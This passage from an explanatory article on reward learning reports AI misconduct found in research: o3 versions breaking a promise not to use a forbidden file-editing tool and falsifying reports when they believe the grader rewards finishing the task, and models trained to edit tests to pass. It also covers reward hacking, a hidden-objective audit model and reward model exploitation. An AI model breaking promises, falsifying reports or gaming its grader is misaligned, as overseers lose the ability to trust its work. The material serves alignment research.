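Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model has usually been trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that the essay had not analyzed this case. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this case on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, using versions saved during a training run that included no safety training.

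The researchers asked whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader, the process that scores its answers, would change what the model did. Telling the model what the grader wants could make it suspect a test, so they instead trained copies of the model on thousands of made-up articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task no matter what and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents had to set the grader against the leaders because a model that hears only about the grader might assume that everyone else wants the same thing.

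Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish a programming task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

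The late version's behavior depended far more on its beliefs about the grader. The 87% figure was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest, but the ones describing a grader that rewards honesty did make it keep its promises. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify a report.

The researchers also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the late version sided with the grader against users and company leaders more strongly than the early version. Much less changed during training when the documents set users against leaders with no grader involved, so the late version probably wasn't just better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks but uncertain on others, and it was measured in a single training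 run.

Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests. On one style choice, the cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had probably learned something broader than how to edit tests.

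In an earlier experiment, Marks and colleagues (2025) also used made-up documents to teach a language model which biases reward models have. They trained the model to exploit those biases, which gave auditors a known hidden objective to look for. According to Højmark and colleagues, models that learned what reward models prefer then behaved accordingly.

These results weaken the view that reward only shapes habits, since o3's behavior depended on what it believed would earn reward. They do not settle the dispute with Turner, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values reward in itself or wants it for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

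The CoinRun agents also show why a better grader may not be enough. A model that pursues what its developers intend and one that pursues a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Training then can't penalize the score-seeking model, and the two behave differently only when the grader is absent or wrong.

### The case for working on the reward

Leike and colleagues' 2018 proposal focused on the reward. They hoped that a good enough reward model could deal with a class of safety problems, including harmful side effects and resistance to being switched off, by giving such behavior a low reward. One advantage they saw was that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimizing for.

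If that last claim refers to the trained policy, CoinRun is a counterexample. But Leike and colleagues had already described a "reward-result gap" between the reward an agent receives and the reward it appears to optimize. They listed it among five main challenges and suggested narrowing it with adversarial training, which looks for situations where the agent fails. The regret-based methods for the cheese game work in much the same way.

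A separate reward model also makes failures easier to diagnose. If an agent behaves badly and the reward model scores the behavior highly, the reward is wrong. If the score is low, the problem is in the policy or its training. A policy trained directly on human feedback has no separate score to check.

People may also be unable to judge an agent's work, a problem that better generalization cannot solve. Leike and colleagues propose training assistants to help them. To judge a fantasy novel, for example, a person could use one assistant that summarizes the plot and another that checks the grammar. These assistants would learn from reward models trained on the person's feedback, and would then help the person train the agent that writes the novel. The proposal depends on work being easier to judge than to produce at every stage, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether small errors by the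 assistants would grow into larger ones.

A bad reward can also make an agent fail. In an Atari experiment, researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent on it. The score from the reward model kept rising while the true game score collapsed. Better generalization would not have helped this agent, because it was learning what the reward model rewarded. Leike and colleagues call this exploitation of the reward model possibly the greatest weakness of their approach, and recommend collecting new feedback while the agent trains.

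Even the remedy for CoinRun depends on a good reward. Moving the coin in some training levels works because the game still gives 10 points for the coin and nothing for the wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is reliable in the unusual levels, and acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in those cases. A reward model trained only on coins next to walls might reward the wall in the new levels too, and the policy would then learn nothing about coins from the extra variety.

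Some reward models also guide actions directly, as PlaNet's did when it planned. Ngo and colleagues point out that if such a reward model is biased, better predictions of what will happen next can lead to worse outcomes, because the system plans more competently toward the wrong goal. In best-of-n sampling, a reward model's mistakes can affect the output a user receives even if nobody trains a policy on its scores.
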